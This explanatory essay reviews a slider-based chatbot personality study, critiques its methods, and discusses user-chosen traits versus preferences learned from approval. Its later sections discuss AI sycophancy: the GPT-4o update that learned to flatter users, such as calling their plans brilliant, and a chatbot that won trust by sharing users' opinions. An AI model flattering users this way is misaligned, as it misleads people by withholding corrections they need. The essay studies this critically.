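Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Flexible*, gave 60 people much finer control than ChatGPT does. Their chatbot, based on GPT-4.1, had eight sliders with five levels each. The dimensions came from earlier research on how GPT-3 talks to people, and the prompt defined every level:

| Dimension | Lowest level | Highest level |
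|---|---|---|
| Decency | Rude, mocking | Gracious, protective of feelings |
| Profoundness | Shallow, casual | Philosophical, poetic |
| Instability | Calm, steady | Erratic, emotional |
| Vibrancy | Flat, minimal | Dramatic, expressive |
| Engagement | Detached, brief | Chatty, curious, often affirming |
| Neuroticism | Confident, decisive | Anxious, in need of reassurance |
| Serviceability | Passive, little help unless asked | Thorough, quick to solve problems |
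| Subservience | Independent, may challenge the user | Obedient, always agrees |

Participants had three conversations of six turns each. They set all the sliders beforehand and could adjust one slider after each turn. The software sent the current values to the model with every message.

The researchers grouped people with similar settings. For the informational task, 47 per cent of participants were in a group that wanted a lively, thoughtful and helpful chatbot, and 38 per cent were in one that set only serviceability (helpfulness) high. For the emotional task, the largest group chose high serviceability, profoundness, engagement and decency. For advice on leading a team, the largest group stressed only serviceability and decency. Serviceability was the only quality that all four groups wanted.

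It is less clear that the kind of task explains the differences, because the "informational" task also involved distress. In that task, participants talked about feeling overwhelmed and losing sleep before a deadline, while in the "emotional" task they discussed a nightmare about a giant talking sandwich.

Jayasiriwardene and colleagues also conclude that people came to want a "partner" instead of a more distant "guide" or "engager". Those words come from group labels that ChatGPT generated and the researchers checked. In the emotional task, the "Supportive Engager" at the start and the "Highly Capable Supportive Partner" at the end were high on the same four qualities, so much of the apparent change of role may come from the names. The researchers' account of how people moved the sliders is inconsistent. In the results, they report that 63 per cent of participants kept experimenting during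 the informational task, but in the discussion they describe most participants as making only minor changes.

A quarter of participants said that moving the sliders made little difference. Some found it hard to imagine the combined effect of eight settings, and seven suggested ready-made personalities as a starting point. One complained about how long the chatbot took to give an answer. The prompt probably caused this, because it instructed the model to save its complete solution for the last of the six turns, even if a participant had set serviceability to the maximum to get quick solutions.

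Participants' trust averaged 3.57 out of 5 for AI systems in general before the study and 3.85 for this chatbot afterwards. The researchers attribute the increase to a good experience and to the chatbot's human-like warmth. But the two questionnaires measured trust in different things, and nobody used a version without personality sliders, so people who like GPT-4.1 might have given it the same rating with a fixed personality.

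### User control and the appeal of flattery

The slider study supports Simo's argument for choice. In the same task, one large group wanted a lively partner and another wanted a plain assistant, so any single default would have disappointed many people. Preferences also differ between countries, but not predictably enough for a company to choose for its users. People also know a setting exists and can change it back. By contrast, OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

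People who can adjust a chatbot's personality may choose one that flatters them. Participants in the slider study could have done this by turning subservience up to "always agrees", but it's mildly reassuring that subservience was not high in any of the main final groups. However, the highest levels of engagement and decency also make the chatbot affirm users often and protect their feelings, so someone could get a rather flattering chatbot without moving the subservience slider. None of the tasks included a false belief for the chatbot to correct, so participants never saw the possible downsides of a more agreeable setting.

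The GPT-4o episode is more worrying because people expressed their preferences by reacting to replies, not by choosing a described trait. Few people would choose a setting labeled as flattery, but many will give a thumbs-up to a reply that calls their plan brilliant. In the experiment by Eder and colleagues, people also gave higher trust ratings to a chatbot that shared their opinions. A menu with honest labels may therefore be safer than a system that learns users' preferences from their approval.

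Products can blur the distinction between traits users choose and traits inferred from their reactions. When OpenAI announced the finer personality controls in November 2025, it said that ChatGPT might offer to update a user's settings if it detected their preferences in conversation, according to SD Times. The user still has to agree to the change.

Very little is known about what people choose outside experiments. The 2.5 per cent figure for the Nerdy personality is a share of responses, not users, so a few heavy users could account for much of it. Even complete figures would not show whether people chose well, because someone who likes a flattering style can't easily notice the corrections it leaves out. An experiment could let some people set a chatbot's personality from written descriptions and others by rating unlabelled replies. Researchers could then test both sets of chatbots with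 the same mistaken users and count how often each chatbot corrects them.
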